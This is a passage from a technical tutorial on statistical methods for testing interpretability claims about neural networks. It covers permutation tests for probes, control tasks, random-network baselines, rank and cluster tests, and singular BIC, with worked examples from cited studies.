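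If 58% of the labels are the same, a probe can score 58% by always giving the more common answer. Fisher's exact test accounts for this by calculating how often shuffled test labels would match the probe's predictions at least as well as the real labels do.

Splitting the data reduces power somewhat. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) compared held-out accuracy with the best possible test for a difference in means between two normal groups with known covariance. Their formulas imply that held-out accuracy needs about 2.5 times as many examples when the difference is weak. For both tests, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of activations, while the number needed to train an accurate probe grows in proportion to the number of activations. A researcher can therefore detect information in the activations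 with far fewer examples than it takes to train a good probe.

### Shuffling the labels

With only 100 examples, researchers usually prefer cross-validation to a single split. They divide the data into, say, five parts, and test on each part a probe trained on the other four. The five probes share training data, so their correct answers are not independent and the binomial test is no longer exact. A permutation test solves this problem by treating the entire procedure as one statistic:

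1. Run the procedure with the real labels and record the accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels across examples and run the whole procedure again, including any choice of layer or penalty.
3. Repeat this with $B$ shuffles and calculate the p-value as $(1+\text{count})/(1+B)$, where the count is the number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels.

As with the independence test of circuits, this p-value is valid for any statistic if the examples are independent, so singular points and separable classes do not invalidate it.

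Leaving out the 1s matters most when there are many tests. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero.

The test's validity also depends on the set of possible shuffles. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the test is valid if the shuffles form a group, meaning that reversing a shuffle or combining two always gives another shuffle in the set. The set of all permutations of the labels is a group, but the set of balanced permutations, which move exactly half of each class into the other, is not. Using balanced permutations can make the test reject far too often, even though they may seem like a good way to ensure that the shuffled labels are unrelated to the real ones.

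#### Predicting a clarifying question

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a permutation test on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The model received 100 requests that conflicted with certain values and put off answering 42 of them, for example by asking a clarifying question. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the model would put off answering, using 8,192 activations at the last word of the prompt. With so many more activations than examples, a probe can fit any labels perfectly.

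Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. The probe's cross-validated balanced accuracy rose from 63% at the first layer to a peak of 87%. From layer 16 onwards, the probe scored higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

This is the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can produce. The researchers probed 20 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.0025 for each layer, which takes at least 399 shuffles. Alternatively, we can apply each shuffle to every layer, record the best accuracy across layers, and compare it with the best accuracy for the real labels.

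The permutation test cannot show whether the probe detects the model's own decision or only a feature of the request, such as its ambiguity. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not produced any of the responses. This probe reached 72%, so the requests themselves probably contained much of the information. To test whether the large model used the information, the researchers removed the direction in activation space that separated the two kinds of response. In two tests on 50 requests each, the number of clarifying responses fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5, while removing a random direction made almost no difference.

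#### Incomplete shuffles

A permutation test is valid for the whole procedure only if we repeat every step that used the labels after each shuffle. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) kept the fitted probe's scores fixed while shuffling the labels, and chose the layer without a separate set of examples. The paper acknowledges the problem and makes no claims of significance. Ramdas and colleagues note that shuffling only the test labels is legitimate if the probe was trained on other data. This tests whether that particular probe beats chance, while retraining the probe after each shuffle tests whether any probe can learn to do so.

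Choosing the best-scoring layer can make a probe look better than chance even when its labels are shuffled. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached 0.622 for one combination of model and writing style. We should therefore compare the probes with real labels, which scored 0.71 to 0.77, with the best shuffled layers rather than with 0.5.

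Comparing averages over many runs is a different test from a permutation test. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) repeatedly draws random training subsets from the same sentences and uses a t-test to compare the accuracies of probes with real and shuffled labels. Because the runs reuse the same sentences, enough of them will make even a slight chance match between labels and activations significant. The study also requires an effect of at least 5%, which reduces this problem. In a permutation test, additional shuffles only make the p-value more precise.

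### Repeated and related texts

Shuffling labels across examples assumes that the examples are independent. Suppose we have 50 reviews and use the activations at 20 words from each, which gives 1,000 rows. The 20 rows from one review are similar and have the same label. If we split the rows at random into training and test sets, the probe can learn to recognise each review and recall its label, even if we assigned the labels to the reviews by coin toss. Shuffling the labels across rows removes this advantage, so the probe scores higher with the real labels than with any shuffle, and the test rejects a true null.

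To avoid this, we need to keep all rows from a review on the same side of the split and shuffle labels between whole reviews. Splitting by review is not enough on its own. Suppose the test set contains 200 rows from 10 reviews, and the probe gives the same answer for every row of a review. The test set then has only 10 independent observations, and a binomial test that treats the 200 rows as independent rejects a true null 38% of the time.

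The number of texts also limits how small the p-value can be. With six reviews, three of each class, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. A retrained probe does equally well if we swap the names of the two classes, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, however many words we use.

A probe's accuracy can fall far below chance when near-identical examples with opposite labels are split between the training and test sets. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each question appears twice, once with a conflict between the supplied text and the model's memory and once without. When a random split put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe usually gave the test version the training version's label, which was the wrong one. Accuracy was 24%, compared with 56% when both versions were kept in the same set.

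*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes the same error in an earlier version of its analysis, which compared preferred and rejected replies. One probe scored 22% because 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data. Another scored 84.5% because the test set contained exact negatives of training rows, and the probe was designed so that it always gave opposite answers to a row and its negative. To test whether the two labels in a pair are interchangeable, we can keep each pair together in the split and randomly swap the labels within it.

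The size of the error depends on the data. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) split written solutions at random, and 97.6% of the test solutions were for problems that also appeared in training. One difference it measured fell from 0.085 with this split to 0.037 with a split by problem. But in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping related problems together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in all five models. Confidence intervals also have to account for the groups, so *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) bootstraps whole questions instead of individual answers.

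#### Shuffling within groups

We can also use restricted shuffles to rule out a particular alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies internal states from a model's written reasoning into other runs, and trains probes to predict which states recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of their main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. A permutation test with these shuffles tests the null hypothesis that the activations carry no information about success beyond the state's position.

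### Control tasks

With enough data, an expressive probe can learn a task even if the activations only identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word.

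They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at predicting parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer is much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0).

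In a control task, a word has the same random label in the training and test sets, so a probe can raise its test accuracy by memorising words. An ordinary label permutation instead shuffles labels across all the words in a text, so the same word gets different labels in different places and test accuracy falls to chance even if the probe memorises. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes but describes them only as random labels for inputs, which omits this difference.

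Selectivity is a difference between two accuracies and has no error rate. To turn it into a test, we could generate 100 control tasks and calculate a p-value with the same formula as before. The null hypothesis would be that the real tags were assigned to words arbitrarily, just as the control tags were. Few people would believe this about parts of speech, so the size of the difference is more informative than the p-value.

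*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether low selectivity shows that a probe is too powerful. Its method, which tunes a prompt instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74% on a control task, only about 20 percentage points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method in the study, although other comparisons suggested the opposite. The paper points out that control tasks assume the activations contain no information about the random labels. But the labels depend on the word, and activations usually identify the word. Low selectivity can therefore mean that words are easy to identify from the activations.

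### Comparison with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recreates this with the random BERT and 300 film-review sentences described earlier. The researchers averaged the activations over the words in each sentence and summarised each layer by its principal components. They then tested the correlation between each component and the sentence's sentiment. Several had p-values below 0.05, but the researchers deliberately made no correction for multiple tests and did not expect these correlations to survive one.Such a correction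 would not remove the paper's other result, that probes on the random BERT beat guessing, because a random network's activations still depend on its input. To find out what training has added, the paper's appendix compares the trained network with many random ones:

1. Train a probe on the real network and record its accuracy.
2. Replace the network's weights with random values, train a new probe on the same sentences and record its accuracy.
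3. Repeat this for $B$ random networks and apply the $(1+\text{count})/(1+B)$ formula, where the count is the number of random networks that do at least as well as the real one.

This is a Monte Carlo test because each random network is an independent draw from the null distribution. Unlike a permutation test, it does not require a group of shuffles. The paper says that no dead salmon artefacts can remain when the weights are fully random, but a 5% test will still pass up to one random network in 20.

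#### Sentiment, parts of speech and geography

The researchers applied the test to three tasks, using 100 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation for each.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The gap between the trained and random networks tended to grow in the later layers.

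The part-of-speech test used 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, the only ones where it was significantly higher than in the random networks. The other layers may still contain information about grammar. BERT starts by converting each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which already reveals much about the word's part of speech. Much of this information survives even if the later layers are random.

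The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. This time, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The null was therefore that training those layers had not made location easier to read. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the outputs of the random layers explained about 38%. In the final layers, the trained network outscored the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores.

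#### Choosing and interpreting a random network

The paper also suggests other nulls, such as partly trained networks, networks with one random block, and random rotations of the activations. Rotations are unsuitable if a linear probe reads the rotated activations directly, because the probe can rotate its coefficients to match without changing the usual penalty on squared coefficients. Its accuracy is therefore the same after every rotation, and the p-value is always 1.

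Rejecting the random-network null supports only a limited claim. We already know that the trained network's weights are not random, and training could make a probe more accurate just by changing the scale of the activations. Failing to reject the null does not show that the network has learned nothing about sentiment, because it may represent sentiment in a new and useful way that does not improve a linear probe's accuracy on 1,000 sentences.

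The test also treats the sentences as fixed, so its p-value does not cover the uncertainty from choosing them. With 1,000 independent sentences and an accuracy of 75%, this uncertainty gives a single fixed probe a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. To generalise to new sentences, we can train probes on the trained and random networks and compare them on a separate set of sentences. For each sentence, we score the trained network's probe as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtract the average score of the random networks' probes. The average of these differences can be positive or negative, so an ordinary t-test works in large samples.

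## Testing how many dimensions, hidden units or clusters are needed

The null hypothesis that all of a linear probe's coefficients are zero defines a flat set. Null hypotheses about the number of dimensions, hidden units or clusters a network uses are rarely that simple. The null that a concept needs at most two directions also allows one direction or none, and the null that three clusters are enough also allows two. If the true number is below the maximum the null allows, the true point is singular or some parameters are unidentified, and the chi-square rule can reject too often or too rarely.

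### How many directions a concept occupies

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each of 13 chat models had one direction in activation space whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some concepts need more than one dimension. They found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

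The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Two averages differ by a single vector, so this method would return one direction even if refusal occupied five directions. To test the number of directions, we need a concept with more than two values. For the days of the week, we can average the activations for each day, subtract the overall average and stack the seven results in a matrix. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the daily averages differ, so to test the claim "at most $r$ directions", the null hypothesis is that the rank is at most $r$.

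Claims about the rank of a probe involve the same kind of null hypothesis. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) limited the rank of a probe that predicts how far apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical tree. Accuracy stopped improving once the rank reached 64 or 128. This suggests that a limited number of directions is enough, but the conclusion has no error rate attached.

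For an $m \times k$ matrix, the points of rank exactly $r$ are regular, and Wilks's rule gives $(m-r)(k-r)$ degrees of freedom there. Points of lower rank are singular.

#### The two-by-two case

Suppose a linear probe predicts two scores from two activations, and the null hypothesis is that both scores depend on the same single direction in activation space. Under the null, the coefficient matrix has rank at most one, so its determinant $ad-bc$ is zero. The gradient of the determinant is $(d,-c,-b,a)$, which vanishes only if all four coefficients are zero. The singular point is therefore where neither score has a linear relationship with the activations.

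If the four estimates are independent with variance $1/n$, the likelihood ratio statistic is $n$ times the smaller squared singular value of the estimated matrix. (The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in its strongest and weakest directions.) When the true matrix is zero, the statistic has the distribution of the smaller eigenvalue of a Wishart matrix, which is the product $M^\top M$ for a matrix $M$ of independent standard normal entries. We can work out the probability that it exceeds $t$:

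$$e^{-t}-\tfrac12\sqrt{t}\,e^{-t/2}\sqrt{2\pi}\;P(\chi^2_1>t).$$

At the usual cutoff of 3.84, this is $0.0215-0.0180=0.0035$. A nominal 5% test therefore rejects only about 0.35% of the time.

After a change of coordinates, the statistic equals $(R_1-R_2)^2/2$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the lengths of two independent normal vectors in the plane. The lengths are both positive and often similar, so the statistic tends to be small. It averages 0.43, compared with 1 for a $\chi^2_1$ variable.

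We could restore the 5% rate at the zero matrix by lowering the cutoff to 1.68. But the test would then reject about 20% of the time when the true matrix has rank one and its nonzero singular value is large.

#### When the same test becomes liberal

The 0.35% rate depends on the pattern of noise. In *Improved Inference on the Rank of a Matrix*, Chen and Fang (2018) applied a popular test by Kleibergen and Paap, which takes its cutoff from the $\chi^2_1$ distribution, to a zero two-by-two matrix with two noise patterns. When the noise was independent with equal variance across entries, the test rejected the true null too rarely. It rejected too often when the noise variance was five times as large in the second column as in the first, and the errors had a correlation of −0.9 between the two diagonal entries and 0.9 between the other two.

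In this second pattern, we calculate that the estimated determinant is negative 95% of the time. A matrix of rank one has a determinant of zero, so the estimate is usually well away from the null set. The likelihood ratio test with a cutoff of 3.84 rejects 7.5% of the time, and the rate approaches 14.7% as the correlations approach −1 and 1. Concordet's proof that the ordinary cutoff is safe one rank below full rank covers only covariance matrices, whose eigenvalues cannot be negative, so it does not apply here.

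Ordinary linear regression does not have this problem if the errors have the same covariance on every prompt, because we can rescale the rows and columns of the coefficient matrix to make the noise independent and equal in variance. Rescaling does not change the rank, so the test is conservative at the zero matrix. The test is no longer guaranteed to be conservative if the errors are larger on some prompts than on others, or if the prompts come in related groups.

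#### Tests that allow for a lower true rank

One valid way to test whether a matrix has rank at most $r$ is to test each rank from 0 to $r$ separately and reject only if all of these tests reject. Chen and Fang tried this with a six-by-six matrix and 1,000 observations, under the null that the rank was at most five. When the true rank was five, the procedure rejected 5% of the time. When it was four or lower, the rejection rate was close to zero, and the procedure had almost no power against full-rank matrices close to these.

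Their own test uses the sum of the squared singular values after the $r$ largest. They show that in large samples this sum depends only on the noise in the part of the matrix that remains after removing its $r_0$ real directions, where $r_0$ is the true rank. They therefore estimate $r_0$ by counting the singular values above a threshold, and use a bootstrap to simulate the noise in the remaining part. In the six-by-six simulations, the rejection rate was 5% whatever the true rank.

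The threshold causes the same problem as in the adaptive bootstrap for paths. In Chen and Fang's two-by-two simulations, the threshold was $n^{-1/4}$ with $n=1{,}000$, or 5.6 standard errors when all entries have variance one. If the true matrix has rank one and its nonzero singular value is four standard errors, the method usually treats the matrix as zero and uses the cutoff of 1.68, so we estimate that it rejects the true null about 17% of the time. A two-step version instead estimates the rank with a strict significance test. At a level of 0.5%, as in their simulations, that test would wrongly give this matrix rank zero only about 30% of the time.

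#### Shared causes, and one more dimension

A claim that a single hidden cause explains the correlations among several activations is also a claim about rank. Drton proved that the null set is singular exactly at the points where at most one pair of activations is correlated. With four activations, the ordinary rule gives two degrees of freedom. If exactly one pair is correlated, the two-by-two result implies that in large samples the statistic is at least as large as a $\chi^2_1$ variable plus the smaller eigenvalue of an independent Wishart matrix.

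The p-values in Drton's simulation of this case were too small, even though this sum averages 1.43, compared with 2 for a $\chi^2_2$ variable, which suggests a conservative test. They were too small because the bound allows every matrix of rank one, while the tangent cone contains only those with certain ratios between their rows. When the one correlation is 3/4, the allowed ratios cover about 41 of the 180 degrees of possible directions. The best-fitting direction falls outside this range 77% of the time, which increases the distance to the null set.

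Whether the chi-square rule holds also depends on the alternative. So far, the alternative has been any higher rank, but researchers often compare $r$ dimensions with exactly $r+1$. Drton points out that the set of models with one more hidden cause is singular wherever the extra cause is unnecessary. This is true everywhere in the null set, so the chi-square rule appears to fail at every point there, not only at exceptional ones.

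For two-by-two matrices, we can test rank zero against rank at most one. The test statistic is the larger eigenvalue of a Wishart matrix. If we count parameters, we get three degrees of freedom and a 5% cutoff of 7.81, but a test with that cutoff rejects a true null 7.0% of the time.

### Hidden units in a probe

A probe with one hidden layer of $k$ units predicts a score $y$ from activations $x$ as

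$$y=\beta+\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\tanh(w_j^\top x+c_j)+\text{noise}.$$

Suppose the null is that $k-1$ units are enough. If the last unit's output weight $a_k$ is zero, its input weights $w_k$ and $c_k$ have no effect on the predictions, so they are unidentified. The extra unit is also redundant if it has the same input weights as another unit and the two share that unit's output weight. The data then determine only the sum of the two output weights. In both cases the Fisher information is not invertible.

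Robert Davies studied tests with such disappearing parameters in papers from 1977 and 1987. If we fixed the extra unit's input weights in advance, testing $a_k=0$ would be an ordinary test with one degree of freedom. But the likelihood ratio test uses the input weights that fit best, so its statistic is the largest value, or supremum, of a chi-square process, which is a family of correlated $\chi^2_1$ variables, one for each choice of input weights.

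Ekvall and colleagues show the effect of this search in a regular problem by writing it in polar coordinates, which makes one parameter unidentified. They describe two independent effects by a length $\xi$ and an angle $t$, which has no meaning when $\xi=0$. For any fixed angle, the test has one degree of freedom. But the best angle points straight at the estimate, so the largest statistic is $Z_1^2+Z_2^2$, which has two degrees of freedom. The 5% cutoff for one degree of freedom rejects a true null 14.7% of the time because it ignores the search over angles. For a hidden unit, the possible input weights form a curved family instead of a circle, so usually no fixed number of degrees of freedom accounts for the search.

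#### A statistic that grows with the data

Fukumizu (2003), in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks*, proved that the search can have an even larger effect in networks with a single input, tanh units and no limit on the size of the weights. If such a network has one redundant unit, the likelihood ratio statistic eventually exceeds any fixed bound as the sample grows. A test with any fixed cutoff will therefore almost certainly reject the true null, given enough data.

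Fukumizu showed that the statistic can grow at least as fast as $\ln n$ when the network has at least two redundant units. Two tanh units with very steep slopes can form a narrow bump, which is nearly constant inside a short interval and zero elsewhere. Bumps in separate intervals fit separate groups of data points, so the improvements in fit they achieve by chance are almost uncorrelated. With $m$ such bumps, the best improvement behaves like the largest of $m$ independent $\chi^2_1$ variables, which is roughly $2\ln m$. If the number of usable bumps grows like a power of $n$, the statistic grows like $\ln n$.

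The proof gives little indication of the error in an ordinary sample. It uses fewer than $n^{1/11}$ bumps, which is fewer than ten even with 100 billion examples. A real probe can fit more bumps and has many inputs instead of one.

Limiting the weights can stop this growth. *Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability* (2013) cites work by Hagiwara and Fukumizu on how the growth depends on the size of the weights. In *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (2010), Rynkiewicz proved that the statistic has a limiting distribution if the weights are bounded and no unit's input or output weights can be close to zero. The limit is again the supremum of a process, so the chi-square cutoff is still wrong. His theorem also assumes that the true relationship is a small network with normal noise, which a researcher cannot expect of the relationship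 between activations and labels.

A simpler solution is to choose the extra units' input weights at random, without looking at the labels, and test only their output weights. Halbert White proposed this in 1989. If the rest of the probe is linear, adding ten random units gives an ordinary test with ten degrees of freedom. The test has less power when none of the random units resembles the missing part of the function.

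We can also use an ordinary test to compare two fitted probes, such as Hewitt and Liang's linear probe and their probe with a hidden layer, by their accuracy on new examples. The test shows whether one fitted probe predicts better than the other, but not whether the true relationship needs a hidden layer.

### Clusters and mixture components

Researchers also group activations, features or prompts into clusters and interpret each one. For example, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) clustered a language model's next-word predictions to find separate skills. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* asks whether all prompts for a task share one mechanism, which is also a question about the number of clusters.

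The simplest model for testing the number of clusters has one measurement per example. Most examples come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a share $p$ comes from a second normal distribution with mean $t$ and variance 1. The null is that there is only one cluster, which means $p=0$ or $t=0$. If $p=0$, then $t$ is unidentified, and if $t=0$, the two clusters are identical, so $p$ is unidentified.

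#### Hartigan's divergence

John Hartigan showed in 1985 that if $t$ can be any number, the usual approximation to the likelihood ratio statistic grows without bound. He conjectured that both the approximation and the statistic itself grow like $\ln\ln n$. Bickel and Chernoff established the growth rate in 1993, and Liu and Shao completed the proof in 2004, according to *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (Shi and Drton, 2024).

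The cause is the same as with hidden units. A cluster at 2 and a cluster at 5 fit almost separate groups of points, and in large samples their accidental fits have a correlation of only about 0.01, so each more distant centre adds another chance of a false positive. Centres up to about $\sqrt{(\ln n)/2}$ matter, so the number of nearly independent chances grows like $\sqrt{\ln n}$. The largest of $m$ squared normal variables is about $2\ln m$, which is $\ln\ln n$ when $m = \sqrt{\ln n}$.

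This growth is so slow that $\ln\ln n$ rises only from 1.9 to 3.0 as $n$ increases from a thousand to a billion. In practice, choosing the wrong cutoff for the sample causes more error than the divergence does. Shi and Drton cite simulations from 1988 in which the two clusters had the same unknown variance. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the statistic was close to $\chi^2_2$, so a cutoff of 3.84 would reject about 15% of the time.

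The problem is worse if each cluster can have its own variance, because we can then make the likelihood as large as we like by centring a cluster on a single data point and shrinking its variance towards zero. Limiting the variances prevents this, but the distribution of the statistic then depends on the limit.

Researchers often model angles, such as positions on a weekday circle, with the von Mises distribution, a counterpart of the normal for directions. Brazzale and Mameli report a proof by Fu and colleagues that the statistic does have a limit for von Mises clusters. With a suitable penalty on the likelihood, the limit is $\chi^2_1$.

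#### Three irregularities at once

If we restrict the second centre $t$ to a range from $-T$ to $T$, the statistic no longer diverges. The null is still irregular because the share $p$ is at the edge of its range, $t$ is unidentified, and the Fisher information for $p$ is zero when $t=0$.

Ekvall and colleagues give a theory for problems with all three features. The limit is the largest of a family of chi-bar-square variables, one for each value of the unidentified parameter. Earlier theory by Andrews required invertible information throughout, and Liu and Shao assumed independent draws from one distribution. The new theorem requires neither assumption. Under its smoothness conditions, isolated points with singular information make the proof harder but do not change the form of the limit.

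For the two-cluster model, fixing the centre gives the half-and-half mixture and a cutoff of 2.71. Searching for the centre requires a larger cutoff, which we can calculate using Davies's upper bound. The bound adds the probability that the process starts above the cutoff to the expected number of times the process rises past the cutoff. If the centre can be up to five standard deviations from zero, a cutoff of 7.1 keeps the large-sample error rate at or below 5%. Doubling the range to ten raises the cutoff to 8.4, so a researcher has to choose the range before looking at the data.

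The same theory covers change points, such as a claim that an ability appeared suddenly at some step of training. If nothing changed, the step is unidentified, and an ordinary test at the most favourable step rejects the null hypothesis too often.

#### Universal inference for mixtures

We can avoid working out this limit by using universal inference, the split-sample likelihood test discussed earlier for variances. It stays valid even if the centre is unrestricted, but it may miss real clusters, since it was very conservative in simulations of other settings.

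Shi and Drton compared the split likelihood ratio test with the classical one in a model with one standard normal cluster and a possible second cluster. Both tests can detect departures from the null that shrink like $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, so splitting the data does not worsen the rate. The split test can still require a constant factor more observations. The result covers only one-dimensional data and a main cluster with known mean and variance, while activations usually have thousands of dimensions.

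Even a valid test of the number of normal components may not give the number of clusters. Activations often have skewed or heavy-tailed distributions, and two normal components can fit a single skewed group better than one can. With enough data, the test will correctly reject the hypothesis of one normal component, even though there is only one group.

### BIC and the learning coefficient

Instead of testing one number against another, researchers often choose the number with the best penalised fit. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of a model with $d$ parameters is

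$$\text{BIC}=\ell_{\max}-\frac d2\ln n,$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the best log-likelihood. BIC approximates the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior distribution of the parameters. In this form, a higher score is better.

The penalty comes from the volume of parameter values that fit almost as well as the best one. In a regular model, the log-likelihood is close to a quadratic near its peak, and this volume shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$. In a singular model, many more parameter values fit almost equally well, so the volume shrinks more slowly. Sumio Watanabe showed that the logarithm of the marginal likelihood then behaves like

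$$\ell_0-\lambda\ln n+(m-1)\ln\ln n,$$

where $\ell_0$ is the log-likelihood of the true distribution. The number $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number called its multiplicity. In a regular model, $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$. In a singular model with a smooth positive prior, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$ and depends on the true distribution.

Drton and Plummer (2013) illustrate this in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* with a two-cluster model whose parameters are the two means and the share of each cluster. BIC's penalty coefficient of 3/2 is correct if there are two clusters, but if there is only one, the learning coefficient is 3/4. In simulations with 50 to 100 observations, they estimated twice the learning coefficient from how the marginal likelihood fell as $n$ grew. They found 2.98 with two true clusters, close to the theoretical 3, and 1.62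 with one, close to 1.5.

The same thing happens with rank. The table gives the learning coefficients for a regression with five outputs and three inputs, with the coefficient that BIC uses in the last column.

| Rank the model allows | True rank 0 | True rank 1 | True rank 2 | True rank 3 | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | – | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

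BIC penalises a model correctly only when the true rank is the highest the model allows. If the model allows a higher rank, the penalty is too heavy, which helps explain why BIC tends to choose ranks that are too small. BIC still selects the right number in many singular problems if the sample is large enough. Rynkiewicz, for example, proved this for the number of hidden units under his restrictions on the weights.

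#### Singular BIC

The correct penalty depends on the true rank, which is what we are trying to find. Drton and Plummer therefore calculate the penalised fit under each possible true rank and average the results, weighting them by the approximate marginal likelihoods of the smaller models and of the model being scored. That model's marginal likelihood is then both a weight and the result of the average, so we find it by solving a quadratic equation, which has exactly one positive solution. The logarithm of this solution is the singular BIC (sBIC).

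Suppose we compare one cluster with two on 1,000 observations, and the likelihood ratio statistic is 10. The one-cluster model has an unknown mean, so its penalty coefficient is 1/2. BIC favours one cluster by a factor of 6.7, while sBIC favours two by a factor of 4.7. The statistic must exceed 13.8 for BIC to favour two clusters, but only 4.8 for sBIC.

Neither cutoff is meant to give a 5% error rate, so a researcher who wants to control false discoveries still needs a test. If the statistic is roughly $\chi^2_2$ when there is one cluster, as in the 1988 simulations of a similar model, sBIC would wrongly choose two clusters about 9% of the time and BIC about 0.1%. Both rates shrink as the sample grows.

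Singular BIC also requires learning coefficients, or at least bounds on them, and these are hard to derive. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) begins to derive them for models with several hidden causes, and notes that the general method of calculating them is infeasible for problems of practical size. For mixtures, the result can depend strongly on the prior.

#### Learning coefficients of trained networks

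Nobody has a formula for the learning coefficient of a large language model, but researchers can estimate a local version around its trained weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, it takes random steps that favour nearby weights with low loss, and calculates

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\ln n}\Bigl(\text{average loss at the sampled weights}-\text{loss at }w^*\Bigr).$$

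If many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, the average rises little and the estimate is low. In a regular model, the estimate would be close to half the number of parameters.

This number measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, and so how many effective parameters the network uses on its training task. Researchers track it during training to find when the network's structure may be changing. It does not count directions, clusters or circuits. Even in the small regression above, a coefficient of 4.5 is consistent with a true rank of 1 if the model allows rank 2, and with a true rank of 0 if it allows rank 3. We can tell these cases apart only because we know which model we fitted and have a table of its coefficients, and we have no such table for a large network.

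The estimate also has no null hypothesis or p-value attached, and it depends on the settings of the random search. But we can use it in an ordinary test. Suppose we train 20 networks with one method and 20 with another, each from a different seed, and estimate the coefficient of every network with the same settings. The null hypothesis that the two methods have equal mean estimates is regular. Rejecting it shows that the training methods lead to different average estimates, but not which structures in the networks differ.

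## Choosing a test that stays valid and checking its error rate

The joint significance test works for a path and the cutoff of 2.71 works for a single variance, but statisticians derived each for one particular null set. A researcher with a new kind of claim may need a more general procedure, and the table compares five.

| Procedure | Assumes | Guarantees | Cost in power | Cost in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
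| Randomisation | Shuffling or flipping the data does not change their distribution under the null | Correct error rate at any sample size | Usually small | One rerun per shuffle |
| Least favourable cutoff | A known limiting distribution at every null point | Correct error rate in large samples | Can be large where a smaller cutoff would do | Small, once someone has found the worst point |
| Subsampling | A limiting distribution exists | Correct error rate at each fixed null point in large samples, but not near singular points | Varies | Hundreds of reruns on small samples |
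| Incomplete U-statistic | Independent observations and a null defined by polynomials | Correct error rate in large samples, including at singular points | Large for a single weak path | Moderate |
| Universal inference | Independent observations and a correct likelihood | Correct error rate at any sample size | Needs about three times the data in a simple case | Two model fits |

### Randomisation

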